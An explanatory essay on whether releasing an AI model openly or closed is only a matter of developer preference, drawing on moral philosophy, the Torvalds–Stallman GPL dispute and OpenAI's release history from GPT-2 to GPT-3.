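# Is open or closed release of an AI model only a matter of the developer's preference?

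## The claim and the ways it can be meant

Every developer of an AI model has to decide how much of it to share. The developer can publish the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and change the model. The developer can also keep the weights private and let people use the model through an app or a programming interface, or keep the model entirely to itself. Companies have chosen differently since at least 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, and in 2026 the choice became a public dispute. Scores of businesses publicly supported published weights, according to *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), a post by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software.

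The preference claim is that choosing open or closed release is up to the developer's outlook and carries no moral weight. Some developers see the choice as a matter of temperament, where one firm likes to share and another likes to keep control, much as programmers prefer different text editors. Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux kernel, has spoken of software licences in a similar way. People can mean at least three different things by the preference claim, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

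### From closed to open

The main components of a model are the data it learned from, its weights, and the code that prepared the data and ran the training. What outsiders can do depends on which of these the developer releases. They can use a closed model only through a service its developer runs, if at all. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its data and training code are public. The developer of an open-source model gives others the code, the information about the data and the legal permission they need to use, study, modify and share the model.

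People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by over 100 experts, does not class Meta's Llama models as open source because they come with a restrictive licence and without their training code. The parts missing from an open-weight release matter most to people who want to know why a model behaves as it does. The Open Source Initiative gives the example of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it, which they could do only because Ai2 had released the full data and copies of the model saved during training.

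*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) argues that "open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an application programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. Unlike the other levels, staged release is a way of moving along the scale, in which the developer widens access in steps and runs checks between them. Solaiman placed the best-known systems of 2018 to 2022 on the scale and found that closing or limiting access to language models became more common after GPT-2. Large companies kept their powerful models closed, while the most open releases came from groups founded to be open, such as EleutherAI and BigScience. Bengio and colleagues use a slightly different scale, on which the first four levels count as closed. The table follows their scale, with Olmo as the example of the last level.

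| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train the hosted model further for their own needs | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run them on their own computers | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
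| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also run the training code, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | Use, study, modify and share all of it | Olmo (Ai2) |

A model's place on this scale does not determine who benefits from it. Few people own the hardware needed to run a large model, so its published weights may be useless to someone who could easily use a free chatbot. *Beyond Release* (2025) makes this point at length. It distinguishes release, meaning whether a component is available and to whom, from access, which also depends on people's resources and on how usable and useful the system is to them.

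### What publishing the weights changes

Most of the argument about release concerns three practical differences between published and hosted models. Nobody can recall published weights or watch how people use them, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks.

Open-weight models have "no undo button", according to *Beyond the Binary*, a paper by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Websites where developers post models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues say this holds back many casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. A company that hosts its model can also fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas one that has published the weights can only offer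 a corrected version and hope that people adopt it.

The company that hosts a model can also read and log incoming requests and close accounts that look dangerous. Once people run the model on their own machines, the developer cannot see their requests. A licence can forbid certain uses but is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence prohibited it. Researchers have tried placing identifying patterns in the weights so that investigators can trace a model later, but they have not yet found patterns that reliably survive when someone modifies the model.

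A person who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards by retraining it on harmful examples, stripping out the filtering code, or undoing the safety training. Some people weaken the safeguards by accident, since even harmless-looking fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests without anyone noticing. The most promising countermeasure is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may reduce the model's useful abilities.

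The differences between open and closed release are a matter of degree. Attackers still often get past the safeguards on hosted models, and a thief could steal a closed model and circulate it freely against its developer's wishes.

Open release has considerable benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, more than most universities, small firms and poorer countries can pay, but published weights let them study and build on such a model. They can adapt it to legal drafting, medical notes or a minority language that no large company serves. More people can look for its flaws. Users can run it on a private device and keep sensitive data from third parties. They also do not depend on one supplier's infrastructure and fees, as the Open Source Initiative stresses. Solaiman adds the political consideration that when a few rich companies control the strongest systems,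 they also gain influence over how those systems behave and over the direction of the field.

Open and closed release can each leave people worse off, including third parties, who neither made the model nor chose to use it. To assess the harm from publishing a model fairly, analysts use marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what would have happened without it.

### Three versions of the claim

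Developers have no common standard for when they may publish a model. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release. Solaiman concluded that personal values around openness are a large factor in such decisions. The preference claim therefore has some support as a description of how companies behave. But its defenders also mean that there is nothing to appeal to beyond the developer's outlook, and they can reach that conclusion through quite different arguments.

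On the relativist version, a release is right or wrong only relative to the developer's own values. The best argument for this version comes from Harman's *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978) and rests on two assumptions. The first is that a moral demand applies to a person only if the person accepts it, or would accept it but for ignorance of the non-moral facts, a failure of reasoning, or some defect such as confusion. A moral demand is supposed to give a person a reason to comply, whereas a legal demand binds people whether or not they have a reason of their own, and Harman thought that a reason must be something the person could arrive at by sound reasoning. The second assumption is that two people can be equally informed and rational and still accept different demands "all the way down". If both assumptions are true, one person can be under a moral demand that does not bind the other,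 with no deeper moral principle to explain the difference.

One AI developer may believe above all in sharing knowledge, and another in preventing misuse. By Harman's argument, if both have the facts right and reason well, the second may be obliged to withhold a model that the first is free to publish. The condition about facts is hard to meet, because developers disagree a great deal about facts such as how much a given model would help a criminal. Harman's argument also leaves each developer bound by the demands it does accept, so a company that professes concern for the public and publishes carelessly would be doing wrong by its own standards.

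A cruder relativism holds that "publishing is wrong" just means "I disapprove of publishing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* gives the usual objection. If Jane calls eating meat wrong and Eric calls it permissible, on this view each is only reporting an attitude. Both reports can be true, so Jane and Eric don't disagree, even though theirs looks like a textbook moral dispute. Harman saw this problem and answered that two relativists who argue presuppose that they share the relevant values, and that they do disagree as long as they in fact share them.

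The neutrality version holds that a tool is neither good nor bad in itself and that all the moral weight falls on its user. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, illustrates this with a knife, which one person uses for murder and another uses to peel an apple for someone who is starving. A language model can likewise correct grammar or write phishing messages. Few philosophers defend this view in print. Heyndels names Joseph Pitt as the clear exception, for his 2014 article "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Pitt raises a good challenge. He argues that if an object contains values, someone should be able to point to them, but inspecting the object reveals only matter. On this view, values belong to people and show in their decisions.

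Danaher (2017), writing for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, noted that this view appeals to inventors because it seems to absolve them of what their creations do and to favour free and open innovation. He then gave the standard reply, that a gun makes one particular kind of killing much more likely. Miller answers Pitt more directly, arguing that an object's physical properties can carry values in a way that observers can check. AI complicates the question further because developers can train a model to refuse some requests and grant others. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) argues on similar grounds that AI need not be neutral, and notes that most of the earlier debate was about technologies without AI.

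Pitt's thesis is about objects, but releasing a model is something a person does. Even someone who agrees with Pitt that a knife is neutral must also assume that responsibility for misuse passes entirely to the user before concluding that the seller is blameless. Natural language processing researchers were split on this question in a survey that Solaiman cites, with about half saying that professionals should bear responsibility for the misuse of systems they release.

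On the prerogative version, whoever makes a model may release it or not and owes nobody a justification. A defender can draw on John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defence of individual freedom. Mill observed that the winner of a competitive examination profits from the losers' disappointment but wrongs none of them. He also wrote that people are answerable for doing harm as a rule, but for failing to prevent it only as an exception. A developer that keeps its model private seems to do no wrong by either standard, because it leaves everyone where they were. To defend a developer that publishes, the defender can cite Mill's view that the freedom to publish opinions is almost as important as freedom of thought. Weights are not obviously opinions, since they also run as a working machine, but they are a kind of information, and the defender can argue that the two are alike.

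Mill would not have fully agreed with this. He called trade "a social act" and held that anyone who sells goods to the public comes, in principle, within society's jurisdiction. A company that charges for access to a closed model is trading in this sense, so it has a weaker claim to owe no explanation than a hobbyist who never shows anyone their work.

A much milder view is often mistaken for the preference claim. It holds that reasonable people weigh the same values differently. One developer may give more weight to the concentration of power and another to the risk of misuse, and both might be defensible. Someone can hold this view and still think that release matters morally, that some decisions are plainly bad, and that a developer should give its reasons and change its mind when the evidence changes. The relativist, neutrality and prerogative versions each deny at least one of these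 things. Mill made a useful distinction when he wrote that an opinion about conduct without reasons behind it "can only count as one person's preference". By that standard, a developer that can explain why it weighs the values as it does is expressing more than a preference.

### Two tests for a matter of taste

Whether a choice is a matter of taste depends partly on whom it affects. Mill held that society may force a person to act or refrain only to prevent harm to others. He defended "liberty of tastes and pursuits", however foolish others may think them, when a person's conduct affects only that person, or affects others only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". He meant direct effects, since almost anything a person does can affect others indirectly.

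A programmer's choice of code editor falls inside Mill's region of conduct that concerns only the person choosing, since the programmer loses the time if the editor is slow. A manager who forces an editor on a whole team is already outside that region. Publishing a model is outside it too, because it affects people who never consented to the release, such as someone who receives a convincing fraudulent message that the release made easier to write. Withholding a model also affects other people. For example, a clinic that is not allowed to send patient records to another company's servers cannot use a hosted model at all.

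A defender might object that the fraud is the swindler's doing, and that the developer affected the victim only indirectly. Mill discussed a close parallel, the sale of poisons. Poisons have innocent and useful purposes, and he thought a ban would be right only if people bought them solely to commit murder. He accepted a warning label, and he suggested a register in which the seller records the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. A company that hosts a model can keep a similar register, but one that publishes the weights can supply only the label. Mill objected to outright restrictions on such goods because they infringe the buyer's liberty, not because they infringe the seller's. If he was right, the freedom at stake in open release belongs mostly to the people who would use the model, which is a serious argument for openness that doesn't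 depend on the developer's preference.

Mill's test shows only that other people have a stake in the decision, not which decision is right. Mill also warned that harm to others does not always justify interference.

The philosopher R. M. Hare offers a test of the reasons people give. He held that moral judgments are universalizable, meaning that anyone who judges an act right must judge every relevantly similar act right, whoever performs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* retells his example. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If B merely says "I will put A in prison", we may have no argument against him, but if he says he *ought* to, he commits himself to the principle that creditors should imprison debtors when only prison will get the money back. By that principle, C may imprison B.

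The choice of code editor passes this test easily. "I may use this editor because I like it" commits the speaker to "anyone may use the editor they like", which nobody minds. A developer might also say, "We may publish this model because sharing is our culture." The matching principle is that any developer with such a culture may publish a comparable model. Suppose a rival does so, and attackers use the rival's model to break into the first developer's servers. If the first developer then complains that the release was reckless, its love of sharing was never a sufficient reason, and it had been relying on a belief that its own model was safe enough. The same test applies to a closed developer that says, "We may cut off our users whenever we like, because we built the model." It would have to accept the same reasoning if the company that rents it computers cut it off.

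Hare's test has known limits. In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare (1963) insisted that universalizability is a thesis of logic and that nothing substantial in morals follows from it alone. He also allowed that a "fanatic" could escape his argument. A developer devoted to openness, for example, might sincerely accept the break-in for the sake of that ideal and so pass the test. Hare later tried to solve this problem by requiring people to give everyone's preferences, including their own ideals, equal weight, but many philosophers doubted that the logic of moral words could commit anyone to so much. A person can also avoid the argument by making no moral judgment, as B does when he says only what he will do. A defender of the preference claim cannot easily do this, because saying that neither choice is wrong is a judgment about everyone in that position.

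Harman rejected unrestricted universalizability because, on his theory, a demand can apply to him without applying to someone who does not share his values. But he kept part of the principle, holding that if it is all right for me to do something, it cannot be wrong for anyone else in my situation. A relativist developer that publishes a model therefore could not consistently condemn a rival for doing the same in the same circumstances.

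### Disagreement and permission

Informed and well-meaning people have disagreed about openness for decades, but that does not show that there is no right answer and that release is only a matter of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, last revised June 2026) reports that philosophers generally agree that even deep and widespread moral disagreement would not by itself make moral truth relative. The relativist must also show that the parties could not settle the matter by reasoning, and many apparent moral disputes turn out to be disputes about facts. For example, two developers may both want fewer victims of fraud and differ only over whether a new model gives swindlers anything they lack today. Evidence could in principle settle that question, and until it does, their disagreement is little evidence about the nature of morality.

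Some disagreement might well remain even after the facts were settled. A relativist would call it faultless, meaning that neither side is mistaken. A sceptic would say that one side may be right but nobody can know which. The persistence of the dispute is consistent with both views. Even if relativism were true, it would not follow that outsiders should leave developers alone. Tolerance is a moral position about how to treat people one disagrees with, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think relativism does not imply it.

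A related mistake is to infer that a choice has no moral weight because either option is permissible. Suppose a trustee manages an orphan's savings and may properly put them into either of two sound funds. The trustee must still read the accounts, disregard personal profit and answer questions afterwards, and would do wrong by tossing a coin without examining the funds. Both funds are permissible because serious considerations on each side are roughly balanced, whereas either of two code editors is permissible because hardly anything is at stake.

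Mill thought that society should sometimes refrain from holding people responsible even for conduct that affects others, because control would do more harm than it prevented or because people act better when left to their own discretion. In those cases, he wrote, a person should answer to his own conscience, "judging himself all the more rigidly" because nobody else can. A developer could accept that no law should dictate its release decisions and still have duties about how it makes them. Those duties would include running the tests that Bengio and colleagues call for before a developer publishes weights: the usual risk tests for closed models, and further tests that account for people retraining the model and removing its protections.

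## Torvalds and Stallman on whether a software licence is a moral choice

Long before anyone published the weights of a language model, programmers argued over whether the choice of a software licence is only a matter of the developer's preference. The disagreement was clearest in 2007, when the Free Software Foundation was finishing version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL) and Linus Torvalds had to decide whether to adopt it for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Richard Stallman, who founded the Foundation and wrote the first GPL, held that choosing a licence is a question of right and wrong, while Torvalds held that it is the developer's own business.

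### The dispute over version 3

Under version 2 of the GPL, anyone may use, change and pass on a program, but whoever distributes a changed version must also provide its source code, the human-readable text that programmers write. TiVo sold a video recorder that ran Linux and published its changes to the kernel, as version 2 required. But the recorder ran only software that TiVo had signed, so owners who altered the code could not run their version on it. Version 3 requires the seller of such a product to give owners what they need to install a modified version.

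Torvalds rejected this view. In *Dual-Licensing Linux Kernel with GPL V2 and GPL V3*, a discussion on the kernel's mailing list, he complained that version 2 requires software in return, while version 3 requires access to hardware (Torvalds, 2007). Some of his reasons were practical. He thought that more programmers shared his outlook than the Free Software Foundation's, and he preferred one excellent engineer to a hundred campaigners. He also pointed out that a manufacturer could satisfy version 3 by putting the software on a chip that nobody can rewrite, which he considered a worse design.

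Torvalds did not think companies were wrong to keep their code secret. In *The Torvalds Transcript*, a March 2007 interview in InformationWeek, he said that proprietary software is not "evil" or "immoral"; "it just doesn't matter". He preferred open development as he preferred science to alchemy. He thought alchemy was pointless, though not wicked, because alchemists kept their methods secret and so could not build on each other's work.

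The Linux kernel stayed on version 2 of the GPL. After the final version 3 came out, Torvalds still said that version 2 fitted his aims much better, according to Neowin's *Linus Torvalds still sticking with GPL 2*. Manufacturers therefore remained free to sell locked devices that run Linux. This disadvantages owners who want to repair or change the software on those devices but cannot.

### Torvalds's argument from design

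Torvalds made the moral part of his case in several messages on 18 and 20 June 2007. The following is a rough summary, with his points put in order.

1. Whoever designs a thing gets to decide how others may use it.
2. People should treat others as they would like others to treat them, so a designer who wants this respect must show it to other designers.
3. Torvalds started and designed the kernel. People who change it are improving his design, so he may ask for their changes back.
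4. A hardware manufacturer designed its device, so the manufacturer decides whether the device runs altered software. The kernel's licence should not reach that far.
5. Each designer's choice of licence is therefore a private choice, and others should respect it even if they would have chosen differently.

This is the prerogative version of the preference claim, applied to software. But Torvalds's argument is still a moral one about who has the right to decide. He wrote that he had the "moral authority" to ask for changes to the kernel, because the people who made them "didn't design it, they just improved on it". He thought it would be wrong of him to ask for anything more.

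Torvalds's argument cannot rest on moral relativism, although one of his remarks sounds relativist. He wrote to a programmer named Dave Neuer that morals are so personal that nobody can really argue about them except in regard to their own behaviour. But his argument uses the rule of treating others as one would like to be treated and the demand that people respect a designer's choice, and both apply to everyone. In the same message he called it hypocritical to campaign for freedom while denying him the freedom to choose his licence, which is a moral criticism of other people's behaviour.

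The weakest step is the first one, for which Torvalds gave little argument. Copyright law gives authors control over their programs, but he could not appeal to it here because he insisted that legality and morality are separate. Designing something plausibly gives a person some say over it, but the two sides disagreed about how much. TiVo designed the recorder, but its customers paid for it and owned it, and the argument covers only what designers owe each other. Torvalds said that he limits his children's ability to upgrade Linux on their computers, and took this to show that controlling other people's hardware can be acceptable. But a parent has a guardian's authority over children, which a manufacturer does not have over its adult customers. A better defence would be that customers agreed to the restriction when they bought the device, although that depends on whether they knew about it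 and had an alternative.

Neuer also pointed out that many people besides Torvalds hold copyright in parts of the kernel. He thought a fair number of them had understood the licence as protecting the freedoms of everyone who later received the code. If authorship gives moral authority, these contributors have some of it too.

Torvalds was milder nine years later, when he told LinuxCon that licences are "a personal issue", according to FOSS Force's *Torvalds at LinuxCon Part III* (2016). He said he understood programmers who sell proprietary software to feed their children, and added "I don't want to judge". But in the same answer he explained his own choice by its effect on contributors, which someone choosing a text editor doesn't need to consider. He said outside developers worry that a large company will take advantage of their work, and that under the GPL they can be sure nobody can take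 the code away. He thought the BSD licence, which lets recipients close the code, was fine for "code you don't care about".

### Stallman's duty to the user

Stallman believes every user of a program should have four freedoms: to run it for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. Users need the source code to study or change a program. He calls software free if it gives users all four freedoms, whatever its price, and he believes a developer who withholds any of them wrongs the users.

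Stallman has argued for this in at least two ways. In *Why Software Should Be Free* (1992), he asked who should decide whether someone with a copy of a program may copy it for another person who wants one. Part of his answer is about waste. In the text that the GNU Project publishes, he compares restrictions on software to toll booths on a road. He argues that they make programs more expensive to write and distribute and less satisfying to use, so society should find another way to pay programmers. This argument depends on the facts, because the benefit of restrictions might exceed the waste if licence fees paid for enough good software that nobody would otherwise write.

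Stallman's other argument directly opposes the view that choosing a licence is the developer's prerogative, and it does not depend on adding up harms. Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of computer books, had said that the most basic software freedom is the freedom to choose any licence for the software you write. In *Freedom or Power?* (2001), Kuhn and Stallman replied that this is a form of power. They defined freedom as making decisions that mainly affect oneself, and power as making decisions that affect others more. Users of a proprietary program cannot find out what it is doing, check it for back doors, or stop it reporting their personal information, and if it breaks, they have to wait for the developer to fix it. Kuhn and Stallman answered that "a choice of masters is not freedom" to the objection that unhappy users can switch to another product.

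Stallman therefore sees openness as a duty that users share. In another essay, *Why Software Should Not Have Owners*, he wrote that living an upright life means rejecting proprietary software. Torvalds compared him to the people who come to the door on a Saturday to save you from sin. The comparison may fairly describe Stallman's manner, but it does not answer his argument.

Eric Raymond, a co-founder of the Open Source Initiative, made a better objection in a passage that JT Smith quoted in *Stallman and Kuhn on the freedom to choose licenses*. He said that Stallman and Kuhn themselves want to make decisions that affect other developers more than themselves, which is power by their own definition. Raymond's objection shows that a decision is not wrong merely because it affects others more than the person making it, since most laws and many ordinary business decisions do that. Kuhn and Stallman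 therefore need to show that a user's interest in controlling a program outweighs the developer's interest in restricting it. This seems more plausible for the software in a pacemaker than for a game. Still, their distinction between freedom and power weakens the claim that choosing a licence is the developer's prerogative, because a developer who sets the terms on which millions of people use their own computers is not making a private choice in the sense that Torvalds needed.

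### The right to decide and the right decision

Even if Torvalds was correct that the decision belongs to the developer, the developer could still decide wrongly. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defended this point in "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981). *Subjectivity and Fallibility in the Instrumental and Epistemic Defenses* (Wright 2009) lists some of his examples, including a lottery winner who gives nothing to charity and a campaign worker who manipulates simple-minded voters. Each arguably does something wrong, yet other people should not stop them by force. These judgments are compatible because such a right only protects a person from interference. According to a Pomona College teaching outline of Waldron's article, having a right to do something is not a reason to do it.

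People often confuse whether someone has a right to do something with whether they should do it. Muñoz, in *The Right to Do Wrong*, a review of Mark Osiel's book of that name, gives the example of someone who is told to get a flu shot and replies that they may do what they want with their own body. Even if that is true, it does not show that refusing the shot is wise or decent. A developer makes the same mistake when it answers "it's our model" to people who ask whether it should have published the weights or kept them private.

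Waldron also argued that there must be rights to do wrong. Rights protect whole ranges of choice, such as what to say or whom to associate with, because those choices let people shape their own lives. If rights covered only morally innocent options, they would protect only choices that hardly matter, such as which flavour of ice cream to buy. Bolinger (2017), in *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong*, objected that people can develop their characters by choosing among permissible acts, some of which are morally better than others. Wright asked why, if rights exist to serve autonomy, we should not check whether a particular wrongful act serves it. He answered that people are too fallible and biased to make such checks well, so general rules protect autonomy better. Herstein, in *Defending the Right to Do Wrong*, replied that the critics' objections may limit how often such rights apply but do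 not show that the idea is incoherent.

The prerogative version is weak whether or not there are rights to do wrong. If there are, a developer may have a right to make a bad release decision, but the decision is still bad. If there are no such rights, a developer that decides wrongly has none to appeal to.

There are also reasons to doubt that Waldron's argument protects AI companies well. It covers only wrongs that do not violate anyone else's rights. If Stallman is correct that users have a right to the four freedoms, the argument does not protect a proprietary licence. It also does not protect an open release that violates the rights of its victims. Moreover, the argument is based on a person's need to shape their own life, which applies much better to a programmer deciding what to do with a weekend project than to a large company.

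Waldron's distinction allows a sensible version of Torvalds's view, in which nobody forces developers to choose a particular licence but people may criticise their choice. Osiel, as Muñoz explains him, argues that law can grant wide rights partly because informal blame discourages people from abusing them. If he is right, "I don't want to judge" is a poor policy for anyone who wants developers to keep their legal freedom, because the public is more likely to ask for laws against bad decisions if nobody criticises them.

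### From source code to weights

Both men were arguing about programs that people can read, but nobody can inspect a model's billions of weights for a back door as a programmer would inspect source code. Open weights therefore provide some of what Stallman wanted but leave out much of the freedom to study. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Open Source Initiative has restated the four freedoms for AI, in a definition that asks for sufficiently detailed information about the training data but not for all the data. Some object that the data is the real equivalent of source code, because a model's weights are derived from it. Others answer that privacy, copyright and consent often prevent developers from publishing it.

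Stallman's complaint about dependence applies more strongly to closed models than to the software of 2007. A proprietary program usually ran on the buyer's machine and kept working after its maker stopped supporting it. Users of a closed model have no copy, so the developer can change or withdraw the model.

Torvalds's argument from design is harder to apply to AI models. An AI company designs a model and pays for its training, but what the model learns comes largely from text that other people wrote. If making something gives a person moral authority over it, those writers could claim a share of that authority. It is unclear whether the company is more like Torvalds, who started Linux, or the people who only improved on what they received.

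The largest difference concerns third parties. When TiVo locked its recorders, the people who lost out were its customers. Ordinary source code can also hurt outsiders, as when someone publishes a working hacking tool, but the quarrel over the GPL was not about this, and neither man's theory deals with it well. Torvalds told InformationWeek that the drafts of version 3 were like publishing science on the condition that nobody uses it to build a bomb. He didn't want to limit what people did with his code: "if they do something stupid with it, that's their choice." This is close to the neutrality version, and it overlooks that a bomb mainly harms people who had no part in the choice. Stallman's position has a similar gap, since his first freedom is to run the program for any purpose, whereas some AI licences forbid harmful uses.

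Kuhn and Stallman used their distinction between freedom and power only against closed software, but it can also apply to open release. A developer that publishes a model capable of helping swindlers makes a decision that affects the swindlers' victims more than itself, which by Kuhn and Stallman's definition is an exercise of power. Someone who accepts this argument against proprietary software can't also say that open release is purely a matter of the developer's freedom.

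### Openness as an end or a means

Stallman thinks developers owe users openness, even when the closed program works better. Torvalds values openness because it produces better code and makes cooperation easier. Smith and colleagues found a similar division at a workshop on responsible openness in AI. Seventy-five people registered, just over half of them from universities, a fifth from civil society, and about 15% from industry. After a day of talks, they worked in groups to describe the world they would like in ten years, propose actions that might bring it about, and list research questions. The researchers sorted the groups' notes into themes and looked for proposals that would be hard to carry out together.

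The groups largely agreed about the future they wanted, and differed more once they had to say what anyone should do. The researchers identified four tensions:

- **End or means.** Some contributions treated openness as a goal in itself, while others valued it only when it served aims such as fairness. One proposal was a "safe harbor" for developers who release open models, and another was to make developers liable for foreseeable harms.
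- **More releases or more usable ones.** Some participants wanted more open models and data. Others thought that people also need training, support and models suited to their circumstances.
- **Compulsory or conditional.** One group's proposals included both "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities".
- **Sufficient or not.** Some expected openness by itself to spread power more widely. Others thought this depended on who builds and governs the models.

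Smith and colleagues write that these tensions reveal no clear "right" or "wrong" actions, which seems to support the preference claim, but a workshop of this kind could not have shown that no right answer exists. It collected proposals without examining what would happen if anyone adopted them. The organisers deliberately avoided pushing for consensus, so the remaining disagreement is weak evidence about whether further argument would have reduced it. Most participants were based in the United States, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge a risk of selection bias.

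The proposals fit poorly with the claim that release is only a matter of preference. Someone who wants to make openness compulsory, or to hold developers liable for harm, does not think release should be left to the developer's outlook. Those who asked for a safe harbour wanted to protect developers from penalties for releasing open models. Smith and colleagues connect that proposal with treating openness as an end in itself, which is also a moral commitment. The participants were closer to the milder view that reasonable people can weigh the same values differently. Smith and colleagues also warn that companies benefit from the disagreement, because respectable values can justify many degrees of openness, so a company can find a principled defence for almost any position.

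## OpenAI's release decisions from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI's founders promised in 2015 to spread AI widely. The company then withheld a language model in 2019, sold access to the next one in 2020, and published model weights again in 2025. One of its leaders said that the early openness had been a mistake, and another said much the same about the later secrecy. Both treated release as a decision that could be wrong, which is not how people usually talk about a preference. OpenAI's critics often said instead that the company did whatever brought it publicity or money.

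### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI began as a non-profit research company. In its founding press release, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), the founders wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", which left room for exceptions for safety.

In February 2019, OpenAI released a small version of its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, along with the training code and data. The full model could continue a text for several coherent paragraphs, though only about half of its attempts were reasonable even on familiar topics. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was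 "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other groups could build a similar model but expected only a few to do so at first, which would give people time to discuss the matter.

OpenAI then published larger versions in steps. The table also gives the average credibility score for each version's text, from people surveyed by researchers at Cornell University.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version published | Credibility score out of 10 |
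|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | – |
| May | 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million parameters | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 |

Between the stages of the release, OpenAI shared the unpublished versions with outside partners and looked for signs of misuse. Before the May release, it considered how easily different people could produce coherent text with the model, how soon others would build an equivalent, and how much demand there was for good uses. In August, OpenAI said it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan.

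When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but it thought the detector was too inaccurate to use alone. OpenAI said it went ahead partly because people rated the full model's text as only slightly more credible than text from the version already published.

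These findings are weaker than they may look. The credibility scores measure how readers react to one piece of text, whereas a spammer cares more about producing a lot of text cheaply. OpenAI also could not watch what people did with copies they had downloaded, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Still, other groups had released larger language models since August, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting longer. The known harm from the delay was to outside researchers, who went without the full model for nine months.

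Some people accused OpenAI of generating hype, a charge that a former intern discussed in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). The digital-rights group EFF took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute had staged the release of a similar model, Grover. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, argued that the field would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was setting one. This is a reasonable defence of the procedure, but it doesn't answer EFF's complaint, because people who think the first warning was exaggerated may ignore a later, justified one.

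### GPT-3 and the statement that openness was wrong

In 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an API. The first of its three main reasons was that selling access would help pay for its research, and another was safety. In a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) recalled thinking that it could not predict what people would do with the model, and that it could restrict an API, but not published weights, if some uses proved harmful.

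Reporters noticed OpenAI's change of tone. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) opened by contrasting OpenAI's earlier decision to withhold its text generator for fear of misuse with its new plan to sell the technology. TechTalks saw clear signs that OpenAI was becoming a product company, and pointed to the supercomputer Microsoft had built exclusively for it.

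Safety and money both favoured an API, so it is hard to tell from the decision which mattered more. But the safety reason was real. OpenAI told the NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the hackers had been running the models on their own machines, OpenAI would have had no accounts to close. OpenAI had an interest in giving this account, but it is hard to dispute that an API let it cut users off. It also continued to publish the weights of some other models, such as Whisper, which transcribes speech.

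OpenAI's position changed most clearly in March 2023, around the launch of GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, told The Verge of the company's earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He argued that open-sourcing AI makes no sense if it will eventually be extremely powerful, and he expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years.

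Sutskever thought OpenAI had made a mistake, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that release is only a matter of preference. Someone who stops liking a text editor has not discovered that they were wrong to like it. Sutskever's reason also applied to every developer, whatever its culture.

In a talk the following month, published as Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), Sutskever accepted that openness keeps power from concentrating among the people who build AI. He thought it would be irresponsible to open the powerful models of the future, but said current models were not that capable. That argument does not explain why OpenAI kept its current models closed. Critics offered a commercial explanation. A news report on downes.ca noted that OpenAI had given up its purely non-profit form to secure billions in investment, mainly from Microsoft, which now had exclusive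 business licences. The founder of a German start-up suggested asking whether OpenAI would consider changing its name.

### Altman's remark and the return to open weights

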